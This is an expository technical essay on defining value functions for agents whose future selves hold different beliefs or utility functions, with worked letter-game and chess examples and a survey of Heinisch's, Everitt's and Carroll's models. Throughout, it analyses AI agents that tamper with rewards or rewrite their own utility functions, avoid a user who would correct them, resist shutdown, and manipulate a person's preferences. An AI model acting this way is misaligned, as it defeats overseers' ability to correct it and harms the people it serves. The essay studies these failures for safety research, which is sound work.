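# Value functions for agents whose future selves have different beliefs or utilities

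## Q-values, beliefs and utilities

A value function gives the utility an agent can expect from a situation onward, according to some utility function and some beliefs about the world. A Q-value is the utility the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and then follows a given policy. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists use these numbers to split a long planning problem into the next choice and everything after it.

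The value of an action depends partly on choices that the agent has not made yet. For example, a person who buys a piano relies on their future self to practise, but by next winter that self may have lost interest or come to believe that the neighbours hear every note. Most textbook value functions assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities will stay the same. Agents whose future selves differ in either respect need a more careful definition, but the standard case must be stated exactly first to show where it fails.

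### Histories, beliefs and policies

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets out a notation for agents that may be able to rewrite themselves. At each time step, the agent takes an action *a* from a finite set, then observes a percept *e* returned by the environment. The history *h* is the full record of actions and percepts so far, and *hae* is that history followed by one more action and percept.

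Value functions in reinforcement learning usually take an environment state as input. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) defines them on histories instead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this is because, in the general case, no simpler summary of the past keeps everything the agent needs.

A belief, ρ, gives the probability ρ(e | ha) of each next percept e, given the history h and action a. Everitt and colleagues require every percept to have a probability above zero, so that the agent can still make predictions whatever it sees. A policy, π, picks an action for every history, including histories the agent will never encounter. A utility function, u, rates how good each history is with a number between 0 and 1. Utility doesn't specifically mean pleasure; the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* use the word for whatever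 motivates an agent, including moral commitments.

The last quantity is the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Utility received k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so later utility counts for less. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that a small factor makes the agent short-sighted. Utility ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value when γ = 0.5 and about nine tenths when γ = 0.99.

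### Rewards and utilities

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each percept the agent receives from its environment consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A utility function is instead part of the agent's own specification, and it scores the agent's whole history h of actions and percepts. Reward is the special case in which the score equals the last reward received, u(h) = r.

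Many other agents fit the same framework. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau define four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. One maximises reward. Another gets utility 1 when it reaches a goal, and a third gets utility 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. The fourth gets the most utility from histories that its own belief ρ rated improbable, so it seeks surprises. This agent's belief and utility are hard to treat as separate parts, because its utility function depends on ρ and a new belief would change its aims. Usually the two can be separated. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that any set of beliefs can go with any set of basic desires, meaning desires that do not rest on some further desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it.

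In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch gives a practical reason for keeping reward and utility apart. Suppose an agent receives a reward whenever Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent may further Bob's goals, but it may also threaten him, deceive him or find someone to replace him. A utility function could in principle refer to what Bob wanted, though Heinisch concedes that writing down such a function in advance is harder.

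Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that the utility function still depends only on what the agent can observe, so an agent able to tamper with its inputs can produce a history with high utility while the outside world gets worse. (AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of computable environments.) Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful, because a history contains actions as well as percepts and a utility function can therefore penalise tampering. This helps only where the designer can recognise tampering in the history. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead treats the reward as evidence about a true utility function.

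The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals. If so, a suitable choice of rewards could make separate utilities unnecessary. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that results relating goals to reward sums typically assume that the present state holds all that matters about the past, which a history-based theory does not assume. They replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly.

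### The value of an action

With these parts in hand, Everitt and colleagues define two quantities together:

Q^π(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γV^π(hae)]

V^π(h) = Q^π(h, π(h))

E is an average over the next percept e, weighted by ρ(e | ha). The first line defines the Q-value of action a as the expected utility of the resulting history plus the discounted value of that history. The second line defines the value of a history as the Q-value of the action the policy picks there. The definitions refer to each other, moving one time step forward each round, and discounting keeps the resulting infinite sum finite. The action a need not be the one π would pick, but π chooses every action after it.

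*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same pair of equations for rewards and multiplies the reward sum by 1 − γ, so that values stay between 0 and 1. This rescaling does not change the ranking of actions.

A small game proposed by a commenter on Heinisch's post illustrates the definitions. An agent sends two letters, each either A or B. Its utility function assigns 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. (Some of these values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but this doesn't matter in a game this short.) To include belief and discounting, we add an unreliable line and set γ = 0.9. After sending the first letter, the agent sees "clear" with probability 0.8. Otherwise it sees "dead", and the game ends with a utility of 0. The first step yields no utility, and the payoff comes after the second letter.

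Take the policy that always sends A as the second letter. At the history "A, clear" it sends A and collects 10, so V^π there is 10. Working back one step:

Q^π(start, A) = 0.8 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

If the agent opens with B instead, the same policy leads to BA, and the Q-value is 0. Under the policy that always sends B second, opening with A leads to AB and a Q-value of 0.8 × 0.9 × (−1) = −0.72, while opening with B leads to BB and a Q-value of 0.72.

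| First letter | Q^π if the second letter is always A | Q^π if the second letter is always B | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | −0.72 | 7.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Which opening is better depends on what the agent will do next. Q^π takes that later behaviour, π, as given and computes the consequences.

### What the optimal value takes for granted

The last column shows Q*(h, a), the highest Q^π(h, a) that any policy can reach, so you don't need to supply a policy. *Value of an Optimal Policy*, a page from an artificial intelligence textbook, describes it as the expected value of doing a and then following the optimal policy. In the letter game, the best continuation is A after A and B after B, so Q* is 7.2 for A and 0.72 for B.

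A best policy does not always exist. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that gets a single, undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step on which it takes a certain action. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Discounted utilities of the kind Everitt and colleagues use rule this out. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps can change the total by at most about 0.05 out of a possible 10.

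The more serious difficulty shows when Q* stands written out in full:

Q*(h, a) = Σ_e ρ(e | ha) [u(hae) + γ max_a′ Q*(hae, a′)]

The term max_a′ represents the later self's choice, which maximises Q* computed with the same ρ and u. The formula therefore assumes that the later self shares the present self's beliefs and utility function. Wyeth and Hutter write both explicitly as subscripts, V^π_{ν,u}, where ν is the environment or belief. But this notation still has only one belief and one utility function, so it cannot represent a later self whose beliefs or utilities differ from the present self's.

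The commenter designed the game to show this. Suppose that between the two letters a program predictably rewrites the payoffs stored in the agent's memory, so that AA is now worth −1 and AB is worth 10, with BA and BB unchanged. The later self will send B after an opening A, to get the 10, and will also send B after an opening B. The middle column of the table therefore gives the first self's values, which are 0.72 for opening with B and −0.72 for opening with A. Yet Q* computed with the original payoffs is highest for A, at 7.2. Q* computed entirely with the new payoffs is also highest for A, again at 7.2, but this time on the assumption that the outcome will be AB, which the first self likes least. Getting the right answer requires using the old payoffs to score the outcome and the new ones to predict the second letter.

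Q^π gives the right answer here, provided that someone has already worked out that the second letter will be B. But it takes the policy as given, with no link to the beliefs and aims that produced it. Ring and Orseau faced a version of the same problem. Their first recursion maximizes over the agent's own later actions. For agents whose program the environment can overwrite, they dropped the maximum and had the program returned by the environment choose the next action.

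### How a later self comes to differ

Learning is the most familiar way, and often the least troublesome. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you want an invitation to a party, then hear that Bob is coming and no longer want one, then hear about the free beer and want one again. Your basic desires may have stayed the same throughout. In the notation above, ρ and u have not changed, and only the history has grown.

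The same holds for a belief that mixes several hypotheses. In a longer letter game, the 0.8 chance of "clear" could come from two equally likely possibilities, a perfect line and a line that works 60 per cent of the time. One "clear" then raises the probability of the perfect line from 0.5 to 0.625, and the chance of a second "clear" from 0.8 to 0.85. This is conditioning, which updates a belief on new evidence by the rule of conditional probability. Q* already allows for it because ρ takes the history as an input. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that a standard learning algorithm follows a single policy on histories, even while its table of what to do in each state keeps changing. Problems arise when a later belief is not the old one conditioned on what has happened since, as when a person forgets half the evidence but keeps the conclusion.

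Tastes change too, though some changes are only apparent. In the lecture notes, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red, and then refuses to swap even when offered a pound. A single utility function can represent her preferences at both times if it assigns utilities to histories and she cares about not giving up what she owns. The notes' drinks example is harder to explain this way. You must order tonight's drinks in advance, and can have none, one or two. When sober, you prefer one, but after one you often prefer another. This later preference is real, but it is an open question whether you should defer to it when ordering.

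Damage can change an agent without the agent changing its mind. A blow to the head can make someone more impulsive, and Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. Heinisch adds that the part of an agent's memory that holds its utility function may be overwritten by accident, or by programmers correcting a mistake.

An agent can also change its own beliefs or utilities on purpose. For example, a smoker might take a drug to stop craving cigarettes, or a robot might plug itself into a terminal to patch its own code. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the simplest case of a later self with different aims, in which an agent purely maximises one utility function before a transition and another after it.

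Can a Q-value with an explicit belief and utility function represent an agent whose later selves have different ones? If it can, each belief and utility function in the formula needs a label showing which self it belongs to, and the later policy has to follow from the beliefs and utility function of the self that will act.

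## Separating the pair that evaluates from the pair that acts

A value function can separate evaluating from acting if its formula has room for two beliefs and two utility functions. A belief-utility pair, κ = (ρ, u), consists of a belief ρ and a utility function u. The present self judges the future by its evaluating pair. At each later step, the self then in charge chooses an action by its own acting pair. A textbook value function uses the same pair for both throughout. In the letter game, the two pairs differ as soon as the program has rewritten the payoffs.

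Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use κ for the utility function, belief and discount factor together. Leaving out the discount factor assumes that every self discounts the future in the same way, which isn't always true. A commenter on Heinisch's post pointed out that AIXI has this problem if its planning horizon moves forward over time. Today it plans as though tomorrow's self will look only as far as today's horizon, but tomorrow's self will look further. Adding a third entry to the pair would cover such cases, but two are enough to show how the formula works.

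### Building the recursion

The simplest case is the last step of a game, where the history is h and the self about to act has the pair κ′ = (ρ′, u′). No steps follow, so this self takes the action a with the highest expected u′(hae), weighting each percept e by its probability under ρ′. We write π_κ′(h) for that action.

The present self, with pair κ = (ρ, u), can predict this action but evaluates it using κ, by averaging u(hae) over the percepts, weighted by ρ. The value depends on κ′ only through the choice of action.

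Earlier in the game there is more future to count, and some self will act in that too. A successor map, T, gives the next acting pair. It takes the current acting pair, the history, the action and the percept, and returns the pair that will choose next. Write a = π_κ′(h) for the action and κ″ = T(κ′, h, a, e) for the next acting pair. Then:

W_κ(h, κ′) = E_ρ[u(hae) + γW_κ(hae, κ″)]

W_κ(h, κ′) is the value, to a self with pair κ, of being at history h when a self with pair κ′ is about to choose. The subscript on E_ρ shows whose belief supplies the probabilities. As the recursion moves forward in time, the subscript κ stays fixed, while the second argument changes whenever the agent's pair changes.

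The Q-value needs one more line, because the present self can choose its own action freely:

Q_κ(h, a) = E_ρ[u(hae) + γW_κ(hae, T(κ, h, a, e))]

π_κ(h) = argmax_a Q_κ(h, a)

The last line holds for every pair, including the later ones. To predict what a later self will do, you repeat the whole calculation with that self's belief, utility function and expectations about the selves that follow it.

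This isn't circular in a game with a last step, because you can work out what each possible self would do at that step, use that to work out what each would do one step earlier, and continue back to the present. If the game never ends, discounting still gives W a definite value once all the policies are given. But the policies depend on one another, and long chains of differing selves cause further difficulties.

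In the ordinary theory, if two actions tie for best under Q*, it makes no difference which one the agent takes, because the only self evaluating them values them equally. But here a later self can be indifferent between actions that the present self ranks far apart. Suppose the program in the letter game made all four payoffs equal for the later self. The later self's tie-breaking rule would then determine whether it sends A or B, and so whether the first self's value for opening with A is 10 or −1. So π_κ′ has to include that rule.

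### What the successor map covers

The successor map T can represent all the changes described earlier. When the program rewrites the payoffs, T replaces u with u′ whatever the agent does. When a smoker takes a drug to stop the craving, the new pair depends on the action. When a rover hits an unseen rock, the new pair depends on what the environment does, which T can register through the percept. When a person forgets the evidence but keeps the conclusion, T changes ρ and keeps u. In ordinary learning, T returns the pair it was given.

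This recursion generalises the realistic value function of Everitt and colleagues, who keep the belief fixed. In their model of utility modification, each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world (ă) and the utility function it will have next (u′). The successor map then just reads the new utility function off the action:

T((ρ, u), h, (ă, u′), e) = (ρ, u′)

Like W_κ, their realistic Q-value uses the present utility function to evaluate every later step and the later policy to choose the later actions. But every self has the same belief ρ. They also assume modification independence, meaning that percepts and utilities don't depend on the changes an agent makes to itself. The two-pair recursion lets selves have different beliefs. In the form above, it keeps modification independence, since neither ρ nor u takes the acting pair as an input.

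T could return a policy directly instead of a pair, and Everitt and colleagues also have a model of that kind, in which the action names the next policy. A pair is preferable because, unlike a policy alone, it shows where the later behaviour comes from. Using pairs also loses very little generality. As Everitt and colleagues point out, any policy is optimal for some utility function, at least when the agent cannot modify itself. One such function gives 1 whenever the latest action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. So even a successor that presses the same button forever can be described by a pair, though a rather artificial one.

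T is also a strong assumption because the present self needs to know it. Heinisch handles this by imagining that the agent's current goals appear on a screen that is part of its percept, so for any future history the agent can look up which utility function it would have there. Real agents seldom have such a screen, and predicting a successor without one is a separate problem.

### The rival value functions

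Each of the main alternatives comes from a substitution in the recursion. If T is the identity, the same pair always acts. The next term is then W_κ(hae, κ), the value of κ's best action at that history, max_a′ Q_κ(hae, a′). Substituting this into the definition of Q_κ recovers Q*.

An agent that ignores the change uses the same formula as Q*, even though T is different. It calculates as though κ will choose every later action. An unchanging agent does the same algebra, but the formula is right only for the unchanging agent, because its correctness depends on what T actually is.

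An agent may also evaluate the steps after the change by its later self's utility, replacing u with u′. It may instead replace ρ with ρ′ for those steps, accepting the later self's view of what is likely. If it replaces both, it defers completely to the successor, and the term after the change becomes W_κ′(hae, κ′), the value the successor would assign.

| Value function | Belief that weights later percepts | Utility that scores later steps | Pair assumed to act later |
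|---|---|---|---|
| Q* (T is the identity) | ρ | u | κ, correctly |
| Ignores the change | ρ | u | κ, wrongly |
| Two-pair recursion | ρ | u | κ′ |
| Defers on utility | ρ | u′ | κ′ |
| Defers on belief | ρ′ | u | κ′ |
| Defers completely | ρ′ | u′ | κ′ |

The hedonistic value function of Everitt and colleagues is close to the fourth row. It scores each step by the utility function the agent has after that step, but the original policy still chooses the later actions. They say it would be easy to let the later policies choose them instead.

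Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the last two columns as separate design decisions. The first is which reward function scores the imagined future, and they propose using the current one throughout. The second is whether the agent plans on the assumption that its later selves will follow later reward functions. They call an agent that does so "TI-considering" and one that plans as if it were in control throughout "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time inconsistency, which occurs when a later self will predictably not want to carry out today's best plan. Their TI-considering agent is the same as the realistic agent of 2016. Allowing beliefs to change adds a third decision, the one in the second column.

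### The letter game with two pairs

The letter game is small enough to work through the recursion by hand. This time the line is reliable and there is no discounting, as in the commenter's original version on Heinisch's post.

| Letters sent | Payoff under u (before the change) | Payoff under u′ (after the change) |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | −1 |
| AB | −1 | 10 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 1 |

As before, the later self sends B whatever the first self opens with. The first self scores the two outcomes with u. Opening with A leads to AB, so W_κ(A, κ′) = −1. Opening with B leads to BB, so W_κ(B, κ′) = 1. No payoff comes at the first step, so these are also the Q-values. The first self therefore opens with B.

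An agent that doesn't anticipate the change expects to send A twice and get a utility of 10, so it sends A first. Then the program runs, the later self sends B, and the outcome is AB, which is worth −1 under the original utility function. An agent that evaluates outcomes by the later utility function also sends A first, because it foresees AB and values it at 10.

| Agent | Value of opening with A | Value of opening with B | Letters sent | Outcome under u | Outcome under u′ |
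|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the change | 10 | 1 | AB | −1 | 10 |
| Foresees it, judges by u | −1 | 1 | BB | 1 | 1 |
| Foresees it, judges by u′ | 10 | 1 | AB | −1 | 10 |

Two of these agents assign the same values and send the same letters, so you could not tell them apart by watching them play. Offering to block the program would not separate them either, because neither would give up anything for it. The blind agent expects 10 whether or not the program is blocked. The agent that judges by whichever utility function is in force at the end also expects 10 either way, from AA if the program is blocked and from AB if it isn't. Only the agent that foresees the change and judges by u would give up anything to block the program, as much as 9, because it gets 10 with the program blocked and 1 otherwise.

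To separate the other two, you could ask each what it expects to send second. The blind agent would answer A and be wrong.

The same game also applies when only the belief changes. The payoffs stay the same, but they depend on the letters as they arrive, and the agent sees a report of each delivery. The first self is nearly certain that the line delivers letters faithfully. Then a memory fault leaves the later self nearly certain that the line swaps A and B. After an opening A, the later self still wants AA, so it sends B. The first self expects that B to arrive unchanged, making AB, with a payoff of −1. After an opening B, the later self wants BB, so it sends A, and the first self expects BA, with a payoff of 0.

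If we round the near-certainties to certainties, Q_κ is −1 for opening with A and 0 for opening with B, so the first self again opens with B. If it used the later self's belief to judge the second step, it would value opening with A at 10 and opening with B at 1, and would choose A. Because the two selves have the same utility function here, labelling Q-values only by utility function would not distinguish these two evaluations.

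### Heinisch's agents and a fourth

In her 2012 post, Heinisch proposed three ways for an agent to plan when it knows that its utility function will change. Agent 1 optimises for the goals on the screen now and acts as if it will keep doing so. Agent 2 anticipates the changes and maximises the utility it will experience at each step, judged by the goals on the screen at that step. Agent 3 maximises the utility it will assign in hindsight, judging every step by the utility function it will have at the end of its planning horizon.

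All three agents open with A in the letter game, although only Agent 1 does so by mistake. Agents 2 and 3 can choose differently when some of the utility arrives before the change. Suppose opening with B also brings an immediate 15 under the old payoffs and nothing under the new ones. Agent 2 counts the 15 because that was its value when it arrived, so B is worth 15 + 1 = 16 against 10 for A, and Agent 2 opens with B. Agent 3 values the early bonus at zero because it applies the new payoffs retrospectively, so it still opens with A.

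One commenter questioned whether Agent 1 is really blind. Their first impression was that it would take its expected changes into account, and they used the letter game to ask about this. Heinisch answered that she assumed it would not be smart enough to foresee its own future actions, because AIXI does not treat the agent as part of its environment. She said a computable approximation might learn to predict itself if, after many observations, a simplified model of the agent was among the simplest programs that fit the data.

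Her formula supports the first part of that answer. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a reply post, gives it in full. The formula alternates between a maximum over the agent's next action and a sum over its next percept, up to the horizon, and a single utility function scores the history at the end. Every later action is therefore the best one by that same utility function. If that function encodes the present goals, the formula cannot represent that someone else will choose the second letter.

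Heinisch's main test was the Simpleton Gambit, which she took from Orseau and Ring. The agent can get maximal utility by becoming a Simpleton, which takes the same default action forever. In Heinisch's version, the utility comes from a new utility function that gives every possible future the top score.

She began with a simpler case in which the agent will become a Simpleton at the next step whatever it does. Agent 1 behaves as before. Agent 2 knows that every later step will get the top score regardless, so it cares only about the present step's utility. Agent 3 gives every option the same score and has to use its tie-breaking rule.

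When the agent has a choice, Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 1's choice depends on whether its utility function mentions the stored goals. Agent 2 weighs what it would lose by accepting, according to its current utility function, against the gain from maximal utility later. For example, suppose the maximum is 1 per step, the agent would otherwise get 0.6 per step, and accepting loses it 0.5 now. With no discounting, each later step brings a gain of 0.4, so Agent 2 accepts if at least two steps remain. Heinisch compared this with people who choose bliss over the power to shape their future. She still preferred Agent 2, because Agent 1 plans for opportunities it will predictably not take and Agent 3 rewrites its goals whenever it can. She invited readers to find flaws in Agent 2.

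A commenter replied with what became Agent 4. It evaluates future actions and percepts by its current utility function, while knowing that it will later choose actions by a different one. In the example above, suppose the Simpleton's default action is worth 0.1 per step by the current utility function. Agent 4 then counts a loss of 0.5 now and another 0.5 at every later step, so it refuses.

Agent 4's refusal depends on what it is offered. In *Simpleton Gambit*, AlexMennen describes the offer as a reward larger than the agent could get by doing anything else, and concludes that a utility-maximising agent would accept. Agent 4 should also accept if its current utility function already counts that reward. It refuses Heinisch's version because the high scores in that version exist only under a utility function it doesn't have yet.

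The first reply to the proposal was that, once corrected, it was "just Agent 2 in disguise". The objection had some basis, because the original formula left out the sum over possible percepts, and the obvious repair seemed to produce Agent 2. The proposer insisted that the two were different, but the other participant followed the equations again and still ended up with Agent 2.

The cause was a clash of notation. One side was using u_k to score only the latest step, with total utility as the sum over steps. The other was using it to score the whole history. On the first reading, it is easy to let each later step be scored by the utility function that belongs to that step, which is what Agent 2 does. After the participants agreed to write U for a utility function on whole histories, they arrived at a formula both accepted. In the notation used here it comes to this:

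a_n(h) = argmax_a E_ρ[U_n(h, a, e_n, a_{n+1}, e_{n+1}, …)]

Here U_n is the utility function of the self that acts at step n, and each later action (a_{n+1}, a_{n+2} and so on) is the one that the self at that step would choose using its own utility function. Each action depends on the history before it, so the agent has to compute one for every possible history. The participant who had raised the objection said the result was no longer really AIXI, but liked it.

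Agent 4 is not equivalent to Agent 2. In the letter game, Agent 2 values opening with A at 10, while Agent 4 values it at −1. The two agree when the utility function never changes, or when its changes don't affect how the agent scores any future it might reach. Agent 4 is the two-pair recursion with one belief shared by all selves. Everitt and colleagues named this the realistic value function four years after Agent 4 was defined, and they credit equivalent definitions to Orseau and Ring in 2011 and to Hibbard in 2012.

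The proposer also described Agent 4 as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, that use game theory with each other. The recursion has the same structure, with one player for each belief-utility pair.

### Putting the acting pair into the state

There is a more familiar way to write all this. Instead of giving the value function a second argument, you can treat the acting pair as part of the situation. Let a state be x = (h, κ′), the history together with the pair now in charge. After action a and percept e, the next state is (hae, T(κ′, h, a, e)). Define one policy for the whole enlarged space by letting each pair do what it would do anyway:

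Π(h, κ′) = π_κ′(h)

Then W_κ(h, κ′) is the ordinary value V^Π of the state x, computed with belief ρ and utility function u. The agent's many selves are now one fixed policy, Π, whose actions depend partly on which pair is in charge, so standard methods for evaluating a fixed policy apply. You could simulate many runs of Π with percepts drawn from ρ and average the discounted u, or solve the equations for all states together if there are finitely many. This needs a bigger table, because each history now appears once for every pair that might be in charge there. Heinisch's screen makes the bigger table unnecessary, because the history already shows which utility function is in force.

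So an agent with changing beliefs and utilities has a perfectly ordinary Q^π. Q* is another matter. On the enlarged space it would be:

Q*(x, a) = E_ρ[u(hae) + γ max_a′ Q*(x′, a′)]

where x′ is the next state. Neither ρ nor u takes the acting pair as an input, so κ′ affects nothing in this formula except the label on the state. Q* has the same value for (h, κ′) as it had for h alone. In the letter game it puts opening with A at 10, as the blind agent does. The maximum picks the second letter that is best by u, even in a state whose own label says that a self with u′ will choose it. Adding the acting pair to the state and then maximising brings back the value function that ignores the change.

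The policy Π cannot be optimal at every step for either self. It sends B after an opening A, although the first self's utility function u ranks AA above AB, and it opens with B, although the later self's u′ ranks AB above BB. If a third utility function gave BB a payoff of 2, AB a payoff of 1 and the other two 0, a single unchanging agent with that function would open with B and would send B second whatever the opening. But this function ranks AB above AA, contrary to u, and BB above AB, contrary to u′. It reproduces the behaviour but does not measure how good the outcome is for either self.

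In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may naturally account for later changes, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them. SARSA learns from the action the agent takes next, so it estimates Q^π, whereas Q-learning uses the best next action according to its current estimates, so it estimates Q*.

Each self still has its own analogue of Q*. If we fix the policies of all the other pairs and treat their choices as events in the environment, a self with pair κ faces an ordinary planning problem in which it maximises only in the states where κ is in charge. That problem has its own optimal Q-function. Because there is one such function for each pair, Q_κ needs its subscript, and the selves can't all use a single table of optimal values.

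The enlarged state also leaves open which κ belongs in the subscript. A small grid world from the same 2019 work on reward tampering illustrates this. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two numbers stored on the floor set the rewards, one for rocks and one for diamonds. A number flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. If the agent visits the user's square, both numbers change to the values the user intended, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the numbers wrongly reward rocks.

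The state includes the two numbers, so any agent in this world can track them. Three agents with the same states and transitions still behave differently. An ordinary reward maximiser scores each step by the numbers at that step, so it sets both to +1 and collects everything. An agent that scores the whole future by the initial numbers, and foresees what a corrected self would do, avoids both the user and the numbers and collects rocks. An agent that scores by its current numbers but plans as if it will always be in control has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

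In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make a general version of this point for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change. The transition function gives the next world state and the next θ together. They note that adding θ to the state does not settle which θ should be used for evaluation.

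Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores an exposure at −100. Once the exposure has changed him, he scores each further one at +100. If we score each step with the reward function Bob has at the time, as with Heinisch's Agent 2, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him every time. If we score every step with his initial reward function and he starts in his natural state, the best policy is never to expose him. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under both reward functions.

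The letter game is ambiguous in the same sense, since u favours AA and u′ favours AB. It is also harder in one respect than Bob's case, where the system chooses every action and Bob only judges. There, once the designers decide whose view counts, they have an ordinary decision problem with an optimal policy, and Q* is available again. In the letter game, deciding that u counts does not give the first self such a problem, because the later self will still choose the second letter.

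## Whose utility judges the future

In the letter game, the program changes the agent's utility function whatever the agent does. An agent that can edit its own code can choose whether to make such changes, and its choice depends on whose utility it uses to judge the result. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will generally try to keep their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument, compared three value functions, and showed that Omohundro's conclusion holds for only one of them.

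### Choosing a successor

In their model, each action combines a world action ă, such as a chess move, with a choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. If the agent chooses a utility function, its next policy is the best one according to that function. Either way, the initial policy picks only the first action, and the next policy picks the second. To stay as it is, an agent chooses its current policy or utility function again.

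If each action includes a direct choice of policy, the action set can never list every policy, because a policy picks an action for every history. With three policies on the list, the agent can choose any of them after each history, so two histories alone allow 3 × 3 = 9 policies. A longer list makes the shortfall worse. An infinite list also falls short, because each policy on it can appear in a history. There are therefore at least as many histories as listed policies, and by Cantor's theorem even a choice between two options at every history gives more policies than there are histories.

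Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent choose a policy's name rather than the policy itself. The names could be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into policies. Some policies then have no name, so the agent cannot choose them.

If the best policy has no name, we can always add one. Adding a name also adds new actions, so showing that the policy is still the best one takes some care. The proof starts from the best plan for an agent that cannot modify itself, and defines a policy that follows this plan and selects itself again at every step. No series of self-modifications can do better, because percepts and utilities depend only on the world actions, by the assumption of modification independence, and an agent that never modified itself could have planned the same world actions.

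Agents in the model can make any available change at any step, which gives them more freedom than real designs have. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The extra freedom is useful for a safety result, because an agent that leaves its goals alone with this much freedom should also do so with less.

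### Three Q-values

Let u be the agent's current utility function. The action a = (ă, u′) installs u′, which leads to a new policy π′. The three Q-values are:

Hedonistic: Q_he^π(h, a) = E[u′(hae) + γV_he^π(hae)]

Ignorant: Q_ig^π(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γV_ig^π(hae)]

Realistic: Q_re(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γV_re^π′(hae)]

V follows from Q as before, and all three formulas use the same belief ρ.

The hedonistic Q-value scores the future by a standard that shifts every time the agent changes itself, yet it assumes that π will keep choosing the actions. The ignorant Q-value also assumes this, but scores every step by u. The realistic Q-value uses u throughout as well, but doesn't need π as a superscript because the action itself determines which policy acts next.

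The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets a certain command replace the agent's utility function with the constant 1. An agent with that utility function assigns every position the maximum utility, so it has no reason to play well.

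The example comes without numbers, so the following ones are only an illustration. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step, by its original utility function, if it stays as it is. If it rewrites itself it still earns 0.6 on the present step, but only 0.1 a step from the next step on. Staying is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents. They disagree about rewriting:

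Hedonistic: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

Ignorant: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 6

Realistic: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + … = 1.5

| Agent | Utility that scores later steps | Policy assumed to act later | Staying | Rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at each step | π | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | u | π | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | u | π′ | 6 | 1.5 | Stays |

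Any of the three agents would actually collect 1.5 by the initial utility function after rewriting itself. Everitt and colleagues measure performance this way, using the initial utility function and the policies that in fact choose the actions. They assume that the initial utility function correctly describes what the designers want.

### Why the hedonistic agent rewrites itself

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent can do no better than to set its utility function to the constant 1. A policy that does this at every step scores 1 each time, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). No utility function can give more than 1, so no policy can have a higher hedonistic value.

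Even a chess agent that expected 0.99 a step would rewrite its utility function, because it would value keeping the current one at 9.9 and switching to the constant function at 10. Correcting the agent's prediction of who will act later doesn't remove this incentive. If π′ chooses the later actions, the constant function still gives each of them a score of 1, and Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for this variant. The incentive arises because the agent scores later actions with its future utility function.

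Heinisch's Agent 2 is a little more cautious than the hedonistic agent, because it scores the present step by the old utility function. It would value the rewrite at 0.6 + 9 = 9.6. A large enough immediate loss could deter it, but the hedonistic agent ignores immediate losses because it already scores the present step by the new function.

The proof holds for any world action ă, so it leaves open what the agent does after rewriting itself. The agent may be indifferent to being shut down, or it may care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues don't work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

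Ring and Orseau described a case in which an agent does act as if survival were its only goal, although it falsifies its reward signal and does not change its utility function. They defined a survival agent, which gets utility 1 whenever its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They also considered a reward maximiser whose program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. An optimal agent with the original program will set its own reward to 1, so it gets full reward exactly when its program has survived. It therefore behaves just like the survival agent.

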